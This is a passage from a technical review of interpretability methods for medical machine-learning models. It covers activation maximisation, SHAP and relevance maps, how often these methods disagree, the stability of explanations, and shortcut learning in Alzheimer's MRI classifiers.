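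Analysts can discourage noise in several ways. Penalising squared pixel values prevents extreme brightness. *Learning Shape Features and Abstractions in 3D Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), a paper on detecting Alzheimer's disease, instead fixes the overall size of the input. *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025) describes a total variation penalty, which favours smooth images because it grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels. Gustav and colleagues built their images from waves instead of separate pixels, which reduces fine noise without a penalty term.

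Natekar, Kori and Krishnamurthi (2020), in *Demystifying Brain Tumor Segmentation Networks*, used penalties on size and total variation. They also shifted the image by about eight pixels and rotated it by about ten degrees during the search, so that only patterns robust to these movements could build up. Finally, they pulled the image towards the average brain scan, and strengthening this pull made the result more elliptical, like a brain. A reader who didn't know about the pull might conclude that the network had learned the shape of a brain, when the shape came from the average scan.

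A search can produce much more realistic images by adjusting the input to a generative model, a second network trained to produce images, instead of adjusting the pixels directly. But greater realism makes it harder to tell which parts of an image the classifier responded to and which the generator supplied. For example, a generator trained on chest X-rays would probably include ribs and a heart whatever the target disease. Comparing the images for several diseases might help, since anything they share is more likely to come from the generator.

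### Generated prototypes and real patients

An attribution explains the prediction for the hypothetical stroke patient, whereas activation maximisation would generate the same patient for everyone on the ward. That generated patient might have unrealistic values, such as an age of 130 and a stroke severity of 60 on a scale that ends at 42.

A simpler way to find a typical high-scoring case is to rank real patients by their scores. *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification* (2025) applied the same idea to patterns inside a pathology network. Pathologists were asked to name what they saw in the ten patches that activated each pattern most strongly, out of 10,000 normal and 10,000 tumour patches selected at random. Some patterns turned out to be artefacts in the slides.

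Real examples are always possible patients, and ten of them can show that a class takes several forms, while a single search finds only one local maximum. But a real image also contains whatever usually accompanies the feature of interest. *Probing the Probes* compared two ways of locating a concept such as "boat" inside a network. The images generated with one method contained more water than those generated with the other. Real photographs of boats would hardly have revealed this difference, because nearly all of them contain water. Similarly, if the ten highest-scoring X-rays all show both pneumonia and a hospital marker, a developer can't tell from the ranking which one the network uses. A generated image might show this, if the penalties leave it readable.

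### Intensive-care records

*Clinical Intervention Prediction and Understanding using Deep Networks* (Suresh, Hunt and colleagues, 2017) uses both approaches on data from 34,148 intensive-care stays. The researchers trained networks on six hours of vital signs, laboratory results and clinical notes to predict whether a treatment would start during a four-hour window that began six hours later. For one of the networks, they generated imaginary patient records, which they called "hallucinations", to maximise the predicted need for a treatment. They also examined the ten real patients with the highest predictions.

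Blood pressure fell in the record generated for vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) and was low in the real patients. The results for mechanical ventilation are less clear, because the breathing rate fell in the generated record but the ten real patients had higher breathing rates than those with the lowest predictions. Both findings could hold if the network responds to a rate that starts high and then drops, but Suresh and colleagues did not test this. They took the generated records as a sign that the network had learned relevant physiology without being taught any.

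That conclusion seems stronger for vasopressors than for ventilation. Fast breathing can be a sign of distress and slow breathing a sign of exhaustion, so a doctor could explain either pattern, and a plausible explanation is weak evidence here. The network also predicted the start of ventilation poorly, with an AUC of 0.62, compared with 0.77 for vasopressors. The comparison with real patients was informal, but it relied on more than expert impression. Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that the generated records may be physiologically implausible.

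### Gene expression and brain recordings

Wilentzik Müller and Gat-Viks (2020), in *Exploring Neural Networks and Related Visualization Techniques in Gene Expression Data*, carried out more checks. They used the activity levels of 414 genes in 2,441 samples of immune cells from healthy people. Their networks predicted the person's sex and ethnic group, and how the researchers had stimulated the cells. For each class, activation maximisation generated an artificial profile of 414 values, and the researchers treated genes with large positive or negative values as important.

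They then retrained networks using only the top-ranked genes. Ten genes were enough to identify the stimulation with over 98% accuracy, about as well as all 414. One gene was enough to identify a person's sex with over 96% accuracy, and the top three genes for sex all lie on the Y chromosome. Identifying ethnic group with around 90% accuracy took about 100 genes.

Retraining shows that the selected genes carry enough information to predict the class, but not that the original network relied on them. Any one of the three Y-chromosome genes was sufficient, so a network could have relied mostly on one.

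Wilentzik Müller and Gat-Viks also compared the profiles with saliency maps, which measure how sensitive the output is to each gene, averaged over the samples in a class. The correlation was 0.98. This is limited as independent confirmation because both methods rely on the network's gradients, and in a nearly linear network the activation maximisation search simply follows them. These networks may have been close to linear, since logistic regression predicted about as well. The top-ten gene lists from activation maximisation and logistic coefficients share six genes for stimulation but only four each for sex and ethnic group, though the researchers describe the top genes as quite similar.

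A study of depression offers much weaker support. In *Interpretation of Frequency Channel-Based CNN on Depression Identification*, Ke, Cai and colleagues (2021) trained a network on electrical brain recordings from 34 patients and 30 healthy people. They applied activation maximisation to the first layer and calculated the entropy (a measure of disorder) of the pattern for each recording channel. They interpreted low entropy in the frontal and temporal regions as a sign that the network used them. Their only check was agreement with an earlier study of the same recordings. The first layer also can't show what later layers do with a signal, so it is poor evidence of why the network made a diagnosis.

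### Brain scans and tissue slides

Natekar and colleagues applied activation maximisation to individual filters (pattern detectors) in three networks that outline brain tumours on MRI scans. Without penalties, it produced repeating patterns and noise. Adding penalties produced distinct shapes and textures, but the researchers wrote that it was unclear whether these reflected what the filters detect, and no radiologist assessed the images.

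In the same study, Natekar and colleagues found filters that responded to the whole tumour or to the swelling around it on real scans, and compared some of these responses with experts' outlines. They could have used these filters for a better test by checking whether the image generated for a "swelling" filter resembled swelling, but they left this to future work.

In *Weakly supervised learning and interpretability for endometrial whole slide image diagnosis*, Mohammadi, Cooper and colleagues (2022) worked with 2,910 slides of womb-lining tissue, one per patient. Their network classified slides as malignant, benign or insufficient with 87% accuracy on the test set. To generate an image for each class, they started with zeros and took 1,000 steps to maximise that class's score before the softmax.

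Pathologists thought the malignant image strongly resembled epithelial cells, which line the womb and its glands and give rise to endometrial cancer. Heat maps from another method also highlighted epithelium, in both benign and malignant slides. This evidence is too weak to support Mohammadi and colleagues' conclusion that the network was very unlikely to depend on a spurious cue such as staining. A network could respond to both epithelium and a staining difference, and nobody checked the generated images beyond the pathologists' impression. Testing the network on slides from two laboratories absent from the training data gives better protection against a staining shortcut than the generated images do.

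### A test with four pathologists

There are few medical tests of activation maximisation from 2025 and 2026. The most detailed is a preprint by Gustav and colleagues. They added a final classification layer to UNI, a large network trained on pathology images, and generated images for nine types of tissue from bowel cancer slides and for eleven cancers. Each search ran for 8,192 steps. Four pathologists, one board-certified, then independently labelled real and generated images.

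The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when all the pathologists always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. For the bowel tissues, kappa was 0.75 on real images and 0.31 on generated ones. Fat, lymphocytes, normal bowel lining and tumour remained fairly recognisable, but the pathologists often confused smooth muscle with the connective tissue around a tumour. They agreed very little on the generated images of specific cancers. Some labelled breast cancer as kidney cancer, and melanoma as lymphoma.

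Gustav and colleagues used a related technique, the activation atlas, which averages the network's internal responses to groups of similar real patches and generates images that reproduce those averages. Agreement on bowel tissues was 0.58. Images generated to match an average response to real tissue may be more recognisable than images generated to maximise a score, but the comparison is rough because the two techniques used different layers.

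Pathologists agreed less on the atlas images of tissue types that are also hard to distinguish on real slides. Gustav and colleagues infer that the ambiguity comes from the pathology, not from how they generated the images. This can explain only part of the disagreement on the images that maximise a class score, because the same pathologists agreed far more on real patches of the same bowel tissues.

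Asking pathologists to label the images independently is a stricter test than asking whether an image looks right, but it still tests only plausibility. Gustav and colleagues state that they assessed agreement between observers, not causal faithfulness.

### Do networks process generated and natural images alike?

If an image generated for "cat" shows the features a network uses to recognise cats, it should activate roughly the same neurons as photographs of cats. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested this on Inception-V1, a network trained on ordinary photographs. They generated images for its output classes and compared the activations in each layer with those from real photographs. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

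The generated images scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers. A generated cat was about as similar to real cats as a photograph of a flower or a pizza would be. The similarity rose in the last third. Some rise is expected, because the search directly maximises an output at the end of the network.

Differences in the earliest layers may be harmless, since a generated image can have odd colours and textures and still contain the right object. Geirhos and colleagues accept this but argue that the middle and later layers, which respond to parts of objects and more complex patterns, should process generated and natural images similarly. They conclude that the generated images do not explain how the network processes natural ones. They tested one network and one way of generating images, so a pathology network might behave differently.

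The test would be easy to run on medical classifiers. Gustav and colleagues compared the internal features of generated and real tissue images, using UNI and other networks, but their aim was to see whether distances between those features could replace pathologists' labels. Geirhos and colleagues showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that the generated images mislead an auditor while its predictions barely change.

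### What the highest and lowest points can guarantee

Geirhos and colleagues also asked what a user could learn from a perfect search. They assumed the user knows which inputs give the highest and lowest outputs, knows what those outputs are, and wants to predict the output for a new input.

Two classifiers that predict risk from body temperature alone could both give their lowest output, 10%, at 37°C and their highest, 90%, at 41°C. The first jumps to nearly 90% just above 37°C, while the second stays near 10% until just below 41°C. Activation maximisation returns the same result for both, but at 39°C the first predicts nearly 90% and the second barely more than 10%. A user who can't tell them apart minimises the largest possible error by guessing 50%, which is still wrong by almost 40 percentage points either way.

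The theorems generalise this example. For neural networks, including trained ones, no method of interpreting the two extremes can guarantee a smaller worst-case error than guessing halfway between them. Nor can any method guarantee correctly identifying whether a new input's output is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Knowing that the output only rises with each feature doesn't help, as the temperature example shows. The same limits apply even to linear functions of two or more inputs, because the extremes reveal the signs of the coefficients but not their individual sizes. The extremes are enough to predict the output of a linear function of one input. They can also answer the easier question of whether an output is closer to the maximum or the minimum if the user knows that the output changes slowly enough.

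These results, like the SHAP theorems of Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, concern the worst case. A doctor usually knows something about how risk changes with temperature, but cannot get that knowledge from the generated image.

Geirhos and colleagues still consider the technique useful for exploring a network. They recommend using it to form hypotheses rather than confirm them, and always combining it with real examples and other methods. For the ventilation network, the hypothesis would be that a falling breathing rate raises the predicted need for ventilation. Researchers could test this by lowering the final breathing rates in real patients' records, leaving everything else unchanged, and checking whether the prediction rises.

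## Do the methods agree on the same patients?

The Berlin stroke study compared coefficients, Shapley values and deep Taylor decomposition on the same patients. Zihni and colleagues began with 514 people from an earlier imaging study. They lost 104 to follow-up, excluded 95 because of the stroke's location or the lack of a visible lesion, and removed one with an impossible value. Of the remaining 314 patients, 88 had a poor outcome. The classifiers used seven features: age, sex, stroke severity on the NIHSS, a history of heart disease, diabetes, high cholesterol, and treatment with clot-dissolving drugs (thrombolysis).

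The researchers randomly split the patients 50 times, with four fifths for training and one fifth for testing. In each training set, they discarded enough patients with good outcomes to make the two outcomes equally common, which left about 140 patients for fitting. They trained three logistic regressions, a boosted-tree model, and a neural network with one hidden layer of 5 to 20 neurons.

| Model | Technique | AUC | Features that ranked high |
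|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, no penalty | Coefficients | 0.83 | Age, severity, diabetes and sex; age and severity were not the top two |
| Lasso | Coefficients | 0.83 | Age and severity first; diabetes and sex also high |
| Elastic net | Coefficients | 0.81 | Age and severity first; closest to the trees' ranking overall |
| Boosted trees | SHAP | 0.81 | Age and severity clearly first, thrombolysis slightly above the rest |
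| Neural network | Deep Taylor decomposition | 0.83 | Age, severity and diabetes at a similar level; sex low |

Each test set held only about 63 patients, 18 of them with a poor outcome, so a difference of 0.02 in AUC means little. (The paper's text calls the trees the best performer, although their AUC is the joint lowest.)

Zihni and colleagues concluded that newer methods can produce rankings compatible with clinical knowledge and with traditional coefficients. They could not explain the differences for sex and diabetes, and they advised against accepting the newer explanations without further validation. But they also wrote that developers no longer face a trade-off between performance and explainability. That is a strong claim to base on one dataset, on which the complex models performed no better than logistic regression.

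### Why the five rankings are hard to compare

Each technique explained a different kind of model, so nobody can tell whether a disagreement comes from the technique or from what the model learned. Sex may rank low for the trees because the trees hardly used it, or because SHAP and coefficients measure importance differently. Applying SHAP to all five models, or several techniques to the neural network, would have helped separate these two causes.

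Scaling is another possible explanation. Zihni and colleagues standardised the features but do not say whether this included the yes/no ones. Diabetes has a standard deviation of about 0.43 in these patients, so leaving it unscaled would make its coefficient about 2.3 times as large. Scaling barely affects tree models. If the researchers scaled only age and severity, sex and diabetes would move up in the logistic rankings but not in the trees' ranking, which fits the pattern they found.

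The features had low collinearity, which made the methods easier to compare than on most clinical datasets, where several blood tests may carry nearly the same information. Even so, sex had a variance inflation factor of 1.91, which implies that the other six features explain a surprisingly high 48% of its variance.

The researchers also summarised the techniques' results differently. They gave more weight to patients whose actual outcome the network had assigned a high probability, but weighted all patients equally for the trees. They describe averaging the SHAP values before taking absolute values, which would let positive and negative contributions cancel. It is unclear from the paper whether the software took the absolute value for each patient before averaging.

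Finally, they rescaled the absolute scores so that each model's seven feature scores added up to 1. The bars are then on a common scale, but they don't show the signs. If thrombolysis lowered the predicted risk in one model and raised it by the same amount in another, the bars would be equal and the two models would appear to agree.

The neural network's scores raise a further problem. The paper prints only the positive-weight rule of deep Taylor decomposition, which assumes that inputs are never negative. Standardised inputs often are, since anyone younger than average has a negative value for age. Suppose a neuron without a bias receives these inputs:

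| | Input | Weight | Contribution | Relevance under the printed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | −1 | 1 | −1 | −11 |
| Severity | 1.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 12.1 |
| Thrombolysis | −0.5 | −2 | 1 | 0 |

The neuron's output is 1.1. The rule divides by the sum over positive weights only, which is −1 + 1.1, or 0.1, so the relevances of age and severity are at least ten times the output, with opposite signs. The w² rule would avoid this, and the researchers may have used it for the first layer without printing it. Anyone interpreting the network's ranking needs to check which rule their published code applies there. The network's scores varied least across the 50 splits, but that doesn't make them more faithful, because a method that gave every feature one seventh of the total would not vary at all.

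Zihni and colleagues had no known right answer to compare the rankings with, so they judged them by clinical knowledge. Earlier studies had found age and severity to be the strongest predictors of outcome after a stroke, and the researchers called the trees' ranking the most reliable because it matched those findings best. This criterion measures plausibility, so a faithful ranking would score worse if the neural network really relied on diabetes as heavily as on age.

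The researchers expected thrombolysis to matter less than usual because their patients' strokes were mild, with a median severity of 3, and only about 31% of patients received the treatment. However, their table lists 74 treated patients out of 314, which is 24%. The 31% seems to come from dividing 74 by the 240 untreated patients.

### On a linear model the methods have to agree

Logistic regression is linear on the log-odds scale:

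f(x) = b0 + b1x1 + b2x2 + … + bnxn

Under the marginal rule for Shapley values, adding feature i to a set replaces the reference value ri with the patient's value xi, so f changes by

bi × (xi − ri)

The other features do not appear in this expression, so the change is the same for every set and order, and the average over all orders equals that change. If the reference is a sample of patients, ri is the sample's average for feature i. The result holds even when the features are correlated, because the marginal rule ignores correlations.

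A Taylor expansion around the same reference gives the same answer. The slope of f with respect to feature i is bi everywhere, so each feature's term is again bi × (xi − ri), and the expansion has no higher-order terms.

Activation maximisation returns the coefficients in another form. With a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared inputs, the search maximises

b0 + b1x1 + … + bnxn − λ(x1² + … + xn²)

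The slope with respect to xi is bi − 2λxi, which is zero when

xi = bi / (2λ)

The generated patient is therefore the list of coefficients divided by a constant. If the features are standardised, the penalty pulls the search towards the average patient.

The invented stroke model from earlier illustrates this. Its coefficients are 0.05 per year of age and 0.20 per point of severity. The reference is a 72-year-old patient with a severity score of 3, and the standard deviations are 15 years for age and 3 points for severity.

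| | Age | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Standardised coefficient | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Shapley value for a woman of 78 with a score of 9 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| Taylor term for the same woman | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| Generated patient, λ = 0.5, in standard deviations | 0.75 | 0.60 |

The patient generated by activation maximisation is about 83 years old with a severity score of 4.8. Age ranks first in this profile and in the standardised coefficients, while severity ranks first in the two attributions. Averaging the absolute Shapley values over all patients gives |bi| times the feature's average distance from the reference. This distance measures spread much as the standard deviation does, so the global SHAP ranking is usually close to the ranking by standardised coefficients.

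The rules of deep Taylor decomposition do not normally use a shared reference, so they can differ from Shapley values even on a linear model. For a single active neuron with standardised inputs, the w² rule divides the score in proportion to the squared weights. It would give age 61% and severity 39%, even for the woman whose severity has four times the Shapley value of her age. This order matches that of the standardised coefficients, so a global ranking would not show the difference.

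The Berlin problem may well be close to linear, since logistic regression ranked patients as well as the trees and the network did. If so, the methods' agreement on age and severity is weak evidence that SHAP or deep Taylor decomposition would be right about a complex model. Similar AUCs don't prove the models computed similar functions, though, and the disagreement over sex and diabetes suggests that something differed in the models, the scaling or the rules. A harder test would use a problem on which logistic regression does clearly worse because the features interact or have nonlinear effects. Comparing techniques on a linear model is still a good way to catch software errors.

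When a function is not linear, the choice of reference and the distance over which a method examines the function start to matter. Suppose a score stays at 0 until the age of 70 and then rises by 0.1 a year, and half of the reference patients are 60 and half are 80. The average score is 0.5. A patient of 68 has a score of 0, so the Shapley value of age is −0.5, while the slope at 68 is 0. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) explains such differences more generally by showing that eight popular methods, including KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients, all approximate the model with a simpler function near the patient, but differ in what counts as near and how they measure the error. It also proves that no method can be best for every neighbourhood around the patient.

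### How often methods conflict on one prediction

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at three American technology and finance companies about how often explanation methods disagree in practice. Twenty-two said they almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. Nearly all thought the raw values from different methods were not comparable.

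The researchers then compared six methods on the same models, which the Berlin study had not done. KernelSHAP and LIME run the classifier on altered inputs. (LIME fits a simple linear model to the outputs.) The other four use the network's slopes: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input), gradient times input, and Integrated Gradients. The researchers did not include deep Taylor decomposition or activation maximisation, and none of the four datasets was clinical.

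One dataset covered 4,937 criminal defendants and, like the Berlin study, had seven features. For a neural network trained on it, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders (a negative rank correlation) for multiple defendants. Approximation error in KernelSHAP can't explain this, because the software evaluated all 128 subsets of the features.

Some of the conflict arises because the methods measure different things. The plain gradient agreed well with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed well with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. The linear case explains this pattern, because there the plain gradient and SmoothGrad return bi, which measures sensitivity to a change, while gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with an all-zero reference return bi × xi, which measures a contribution. As in the stroke example,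 age can rank first by one measure and severity by the other without either method being wrong.

Disagreement for neural networks was similar to or stronger than for logistic regression, which also fits the linear case. It was stronger still for text. When a network sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same positions. For photographs, agreement depended on the size of the features. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored large patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90, but Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. Anyone comparing heat maps therefore needs to state the level of detail at which they measure agreement.

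Krishna and colleagues also asked 25 data scientists and academic researchers, about half of whom had taken part in the interviews, to choose between conflicting explanations in examples picked for strong disagreement. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements in which it appeared, and gradient times input in only 7.0%. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third concerned whether the explanation matched their intuition. Some participants said that LIME and SHAP were the methods for tables. These choices reflect the methods' reputation and the explanations' plausibility more than their faithfulness.

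The paper's abstract gives the share of participants who used ad hoc rules or did not know how to resolve disagreements as 86%, but this figure covers only the 14 who had encountered disagreements at work. Seven of them followed personal rules of thumb and five had no clear approach. The other two suggested measuring how well each explanation matched the model.

Measuring faithfulness may not settle a conflict between methods, because faithfulness metrics can disagree too. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* describes this for local explanations of classifiers of tabular data. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) lets developers control during training how much the methods disagree. This might steer a model towards functions that are easier to explain, but if a developer trains a model so that two methods agree, their agreement is no longer an independent check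 on either method.

### Stability when the patients change

Even a single method can rank features differently when the training patients change. Several clinical studies now check this with bootstrap samples, which draw patients at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and about 37% are left out. *Machine learning prediction of oxygen therapy in pediatric Mycoplasma pneumoniae pneumonia* used 100 bootstrap samples from 165 children. The five features ranked highest by SHAP were four blood measurements and respiratory distress, and each stayed in the top five in 98 to 100 of the samples.

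The study concludes that the rankings are not artefacts of the data split or of sampling. But the steps it lists are drawing a sample, computing SHAP values for the best model and ranking the features. It does not mention refitting the model. If the model stayed the same, the test shows only that its average attributions change little from one group of children to another. A model trained on different children might have relied on different blood tests.

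*Unraveling immune-inflammation-aging network interactions* reports similar stability in a model that predicts lasting nerve pain after shingles. Across 100 random splits, age accounted for about a third of the total SHAP importance, and the standard deviation of each feature's importance was less than 5% of its average. But random splits of one dataset overlap heavily. With a four-to-one split like the one in Berlin, two training sets share about 80% of their patients on average. Small variation between splits suggests that sampling noise has little effect, but it doesn't show whether the importances would be similar at another hospital.

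Other studies refit the model each time, which makes the test more demanding. *A Machine Learning Approach for Predicting 30-Day Hospital Readmission* retrains its model on 100 bootstrap samples of patients with diabetes and counts how often each feature enters the SHAP top ten. *Explainable Machine Learning Models for Predicting Functional and Pain Recovery*, a study of patients who had surgery for fragility fractures, fits a model for each of 50 splits and calculates SHAP values only for the held-out patients. It records each feature's average rank, the spread of its ranks and the share of splits in which it reaches the top five. The spread distinguishes a feature that always ranks fourth from one that alternates between first and seventh, since both have an average rank of 4.

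Boosted trees are prone to instability when features are correlated. Each new tree corrects the errors left by earlier ones, so if two blood tests carry nearly the same information, small chance differences in the sample can determine which one the first trees use, and little may be left for the other to explain. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) found that calculating SHAP values from a single large ensemble did not cure this instability, and that one very large model made it worse. The problem would not have been visible in the Berlin data because collinearity there was low.

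### Equally accurate models with different explanations

Retraining a neural network on the same patients can also change an explanation, because training starts from random weights and processes the data in a random order. According to *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), Watson and colleagues showed in 2022 that SHAP values and Integrated Gradients can vary significantly with both.

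Many different models can have similar accuracy, which researchers call the Rashomon effect. For example, if a model uses two near-identical blood pressure measurements, different pairs of coefficients can give nearly the same predictions. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) defines a Rashomon set as all the models whose loss, a measure of prediction error, is within a chosen percentage of the best loss observed. If the best model has a loss of 0.40 and the tolerance is 5%, the set includes every model with a loss of up to 0.42.

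*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only one arbitrary member of a set of models with nearly identical accuracy. It cites work by Brunet and colleagues in which such models gave the same feature attributions with opposite signs, and nothing could predict when this would happen.

Two equally accurate models can still disagree about particular patients, and their explanations could differ simply for that reason. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) rules this out by comparing SHAP values only between models whose predictions agree. It attributes the remaining disagreement to the hypothesis class, the kind of function that a type of model can represent, such as a straight line or a set of trees. This could account for some of the differences in the Berlin study, which used three types of model.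 It can't account for all of them, because the elastic net was one of three logistic regressions, yet no two rankings were more alike than the elastic net's and the trees'.

This matters beyond the model in gene studies, where a list of important genes is often the main result and other laboratories may spend years following it up. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) treats it as established that equally accurate models of gene activity give different lists of important genes. It cites earlier work in which the choice of fitting algorithm and penalty changed the selected genes without a matching change in performance. The paper itself studies the grid of settings that researchers search when they tune a model, because a different grid can lead to a different published list.

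Some researchers average explanations over many good models and report the spread. This is better than presenting one model's ranking as a finding about the disease, but the average may describe none of the models. If half of them give 20 points to one copy of a laboratory result and the other half give 20 points to the duplicate, the average is 10 points each, although no model uses both. Reporting the two groups of models separately would be more informative. A doctor checking one patient's prediction needs the explanation of the model the hospital uses, because only that explanation can help find an error in the prediction.

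## Clinical case studies in which attributions exposed or missed shortcuts

An explanation can also expose a fault that affects every patient. Often the fault is that the model relies on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the data but is not the disease sign the developers meant the model to learn. The hospital marker on a chest X-ray is one example. In studies of Alzheimer's disease on brain scans, similar heat maps have reassured some researchers and alarmed others.

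### Alzheimer's disease: the reassuring maps

Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain. The hippocampus, which is important for memory, is among the first parts to shrink. Böhle, Eitel and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions*, trained a network on MRI scans from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a large public collection. The network correctly classified 88% of 172 test scans as patient or healthy. The researchers then made LRP heat maps with the positive-weight rule and added up the relevance in each region of a brain atlas.

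Compared with healthy people, patients had the largest increases in relevance in parts of the temporal lobe, including the hippocampus. Among correctly classified patients, those with a smaller hippocampus tended to have more relevance there (correlation −0.56). Böhle and colleagues concluded that LRP could become useful to practitioners and increase trust in computer-aided diagnosis.

Some of this agreement follows from how LRP is calculated. LRP divides the network's score for Alzheimer's across the image, so a healthy person with a low score gets a faint map whatever the network relies on. A patient with a small hippocampus may also have more advanced disease, a higher score, and therefore more relevance everywhere. An atlas of brain regions doesn't include the skull or scalp, so ranking its regions can't show how much relevance lies outside the brain.

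In *Improving 3D convolutional neural network comprehensibility via interactive visualization of relevance maps*, Dyrba, Hanzig and colleagues (2021) provide a partial check on the second of these problems. They trained a network on 663 people and tested it on 1,655 others from three studies. Hippocampal volume correlated at −0.87 with relevance in the hippocampus and at −0.62 with relevance in the whole brain, so a general rise in relevance could explain some of the match, but probably not all of it. Across ten networks trained on different subsets of the training data, the correlation in the hippocampus ranged from −0.44 to −0.88.

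They also tested the network directly by moving a 30-millimetre cube across the brain in one healthy person's scan and halving the brightness inside it, which imitated local shrinkage. The predicted probability of disease responded to shrinkage in the same regions that the heat maps highlighted. This is better evidence than a plausible map, although it comes from a single scan. The network also could not use the skull as a shortcut, because software had already reduced every scan to a map of grey matter.

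The network separated Alzheimer's patients from healthy people about as well as hippocampal volume alone. Its AUCs in the three test samples were 0.91, 0.95 and 0.95, compared with 0.92, 0.93 and 0.94 for hippocampal volume.

### Relevance in the scalp and skull

In *Interpretable brain disease classification and relevance-guided deep learning*, Tinauer, Heber and colleagues (2022) trained a network on whole-head scans, using 264 scans from 128 patients with Alzheimer's and 378 scans from 290 healthy people, all from one scanner. Heat maps made with deep Taylor decomposition showed the highest relevance in the scalp and skull. When the researchers trained another network on skull-stripped scans, from which software had deleted everything outside the brain, the highest relevance was along the surface of the brain, where the software had created a new edge.

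Their remedy was to make the heat map part of the training. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the prediction error. Relevance-guided training computes a heat map for each scan along the way and reduces

prediction error − relevance inside the brain

The total relevance is fixed for a given output, so increasing it inside the brain decreases it outside. The researchers kept only networks with at least 90% of their relevance inside the brain. In the resulting maps, relevance concentrated in deep tissue beside the ventricles, the fluid-filled cavities at the centre of the brain.

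The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the percentage of patients and the percentage of healthy people classified correctly. Alignment means fitting each scan to a standard brain, either by shifting and rotating it (linear) or by also stretching it locally (nonlinear).

| Model | No alignment | Linear | Nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, whole head | 71.3% | 74.3% | 77.6% |
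| Network on skull-stripped scans | 77.7% | 79.5% | 82.1% |
| Relevance-guided network, whole head | 80.7% | 86.2% | 83.5% |
| Logistic regression on brain volumes | – | 82.0% | – |

The logistic regression matched the best unguided network using only the volumes of the whole brain, the grey matter and the ventricles. The guided network's lead is less certain than its accuracy of 86.2% suggests, because that accuracy had a standard deviation of 6 percentage points across the five test groups. The researchers also had no separate test set and used the held-out scans both to choose networks and to score them, so the figures for the networks may be too high.

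Another problem with guided training is that it rewards the network for producing a particular heat map. If the map is unfaithful, the network could still be using the skull without the map showing it. The Taylor derivation does little to rule this out, given the problems with its root points. A direct test would be to swap the skulls of patients and healthy people in the images and check that the guided network's predictions stay the same.

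Keeping relevance inside the brain doesn't guarantee that it falls on a disease sign either. Tinauer and colleagues suggest several things the guided network might have detected near the ventricles, including iron, which builds up in the deep grey matter of Alzheimer's patients, and contrast agent left over from earlier scans. The contrast agent might only mean that doctors had already investigated the patient.

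### Testing the hypothesis with altered scans

The heat maps from 2022 suggested that networks classify Alzheimer's scans by the size and outline of the brain and make little use of the texture of its grey and white matter. Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* by removing the texture and retraining the network.

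The researchers took 990 ADNI scans from 159 patients and 990 from 201 healthy people of similar age and sex. They prepared each scan in eight versions, four showing the whole head and four only the brain. In each group, one version kept its shades of grey, and the other three were black-and-white silhouettes. A voxel became white if it was brighter than 13.75%, 27.5% or 41.25% of the typical brightness of white matter, depending on the version. They trained the same network up to 30 times on each version, with different data splits and starting weights.

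| Version of the scan | Whole head | Skull-stripped |
|---|---|---|
| With texture | 71.1% | 81.6% |
| Silhouette, 13.75% threshold | about 62.5% | 78.1% |
| Silhouette, 27.5% threshold | 72.7% | 79.6% |
| Silhouette, 41.25% threshold | 78.0% | 81.6% |

On skull-stripped scans, the network was as accurate with the highest-threshold silhouettes as with the full texture, and its accuracy was stable across all the versions. For whole heads, accuracy varied by more than 15 percentage points, although the paper's abstract describes it as stable across all the versions.

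This experiment is much stronger evidence than the heat maps that prompted it, because it measured the effect of removing the texture. But like the retraining on a short list of genes, it shows only that a network can reach this accuracy with less information, in this case shape alone. To find out whether the network trained on textured scans ignored the texture, the researchers would have to test it on altered scans without retraining it.

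The researchers compared heat maps from the different networks and found moderate similarity. On skull-stripped scans, maps from the silhouette networks had correlations of 0.51 to 0.58 with maps from the texture network. The correlation was only 0.13 for the network trained on whole heads with texture. However, when only the most relevant 10% of each map was considered, the area shared by both maps was at most 17% of the area highlighted by either. The networks seem to have relied on similar parts of the brain but not on the same voxels.

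### Is the outline of the brain an artefact?

Tinauer and colleagues call the network's reliance on brain outlines a shortcut, but whether it is one depends on what the developers wanted. The brains of Alzheimer's patients shrink, and an outline shows some of that shrinkage. A neurologist would count a small brain and large ventricles as signs of disease. The outline is therefore a legitimate sign if the developers only wanted to separate patients from healthy people, although three volume measurements capture it about as well. The network failed if they hoped it would find subtle changes in the tissue. The outline would probably be a poor sign for telling Alzheimer's apart from other diseases that shrink the brain.

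One result supports the view that the networks used real brain shrinkage. Accuracy was 78% on the whole-head silhouettes with the highest threshold, even though no software had cut the brain out of those images.

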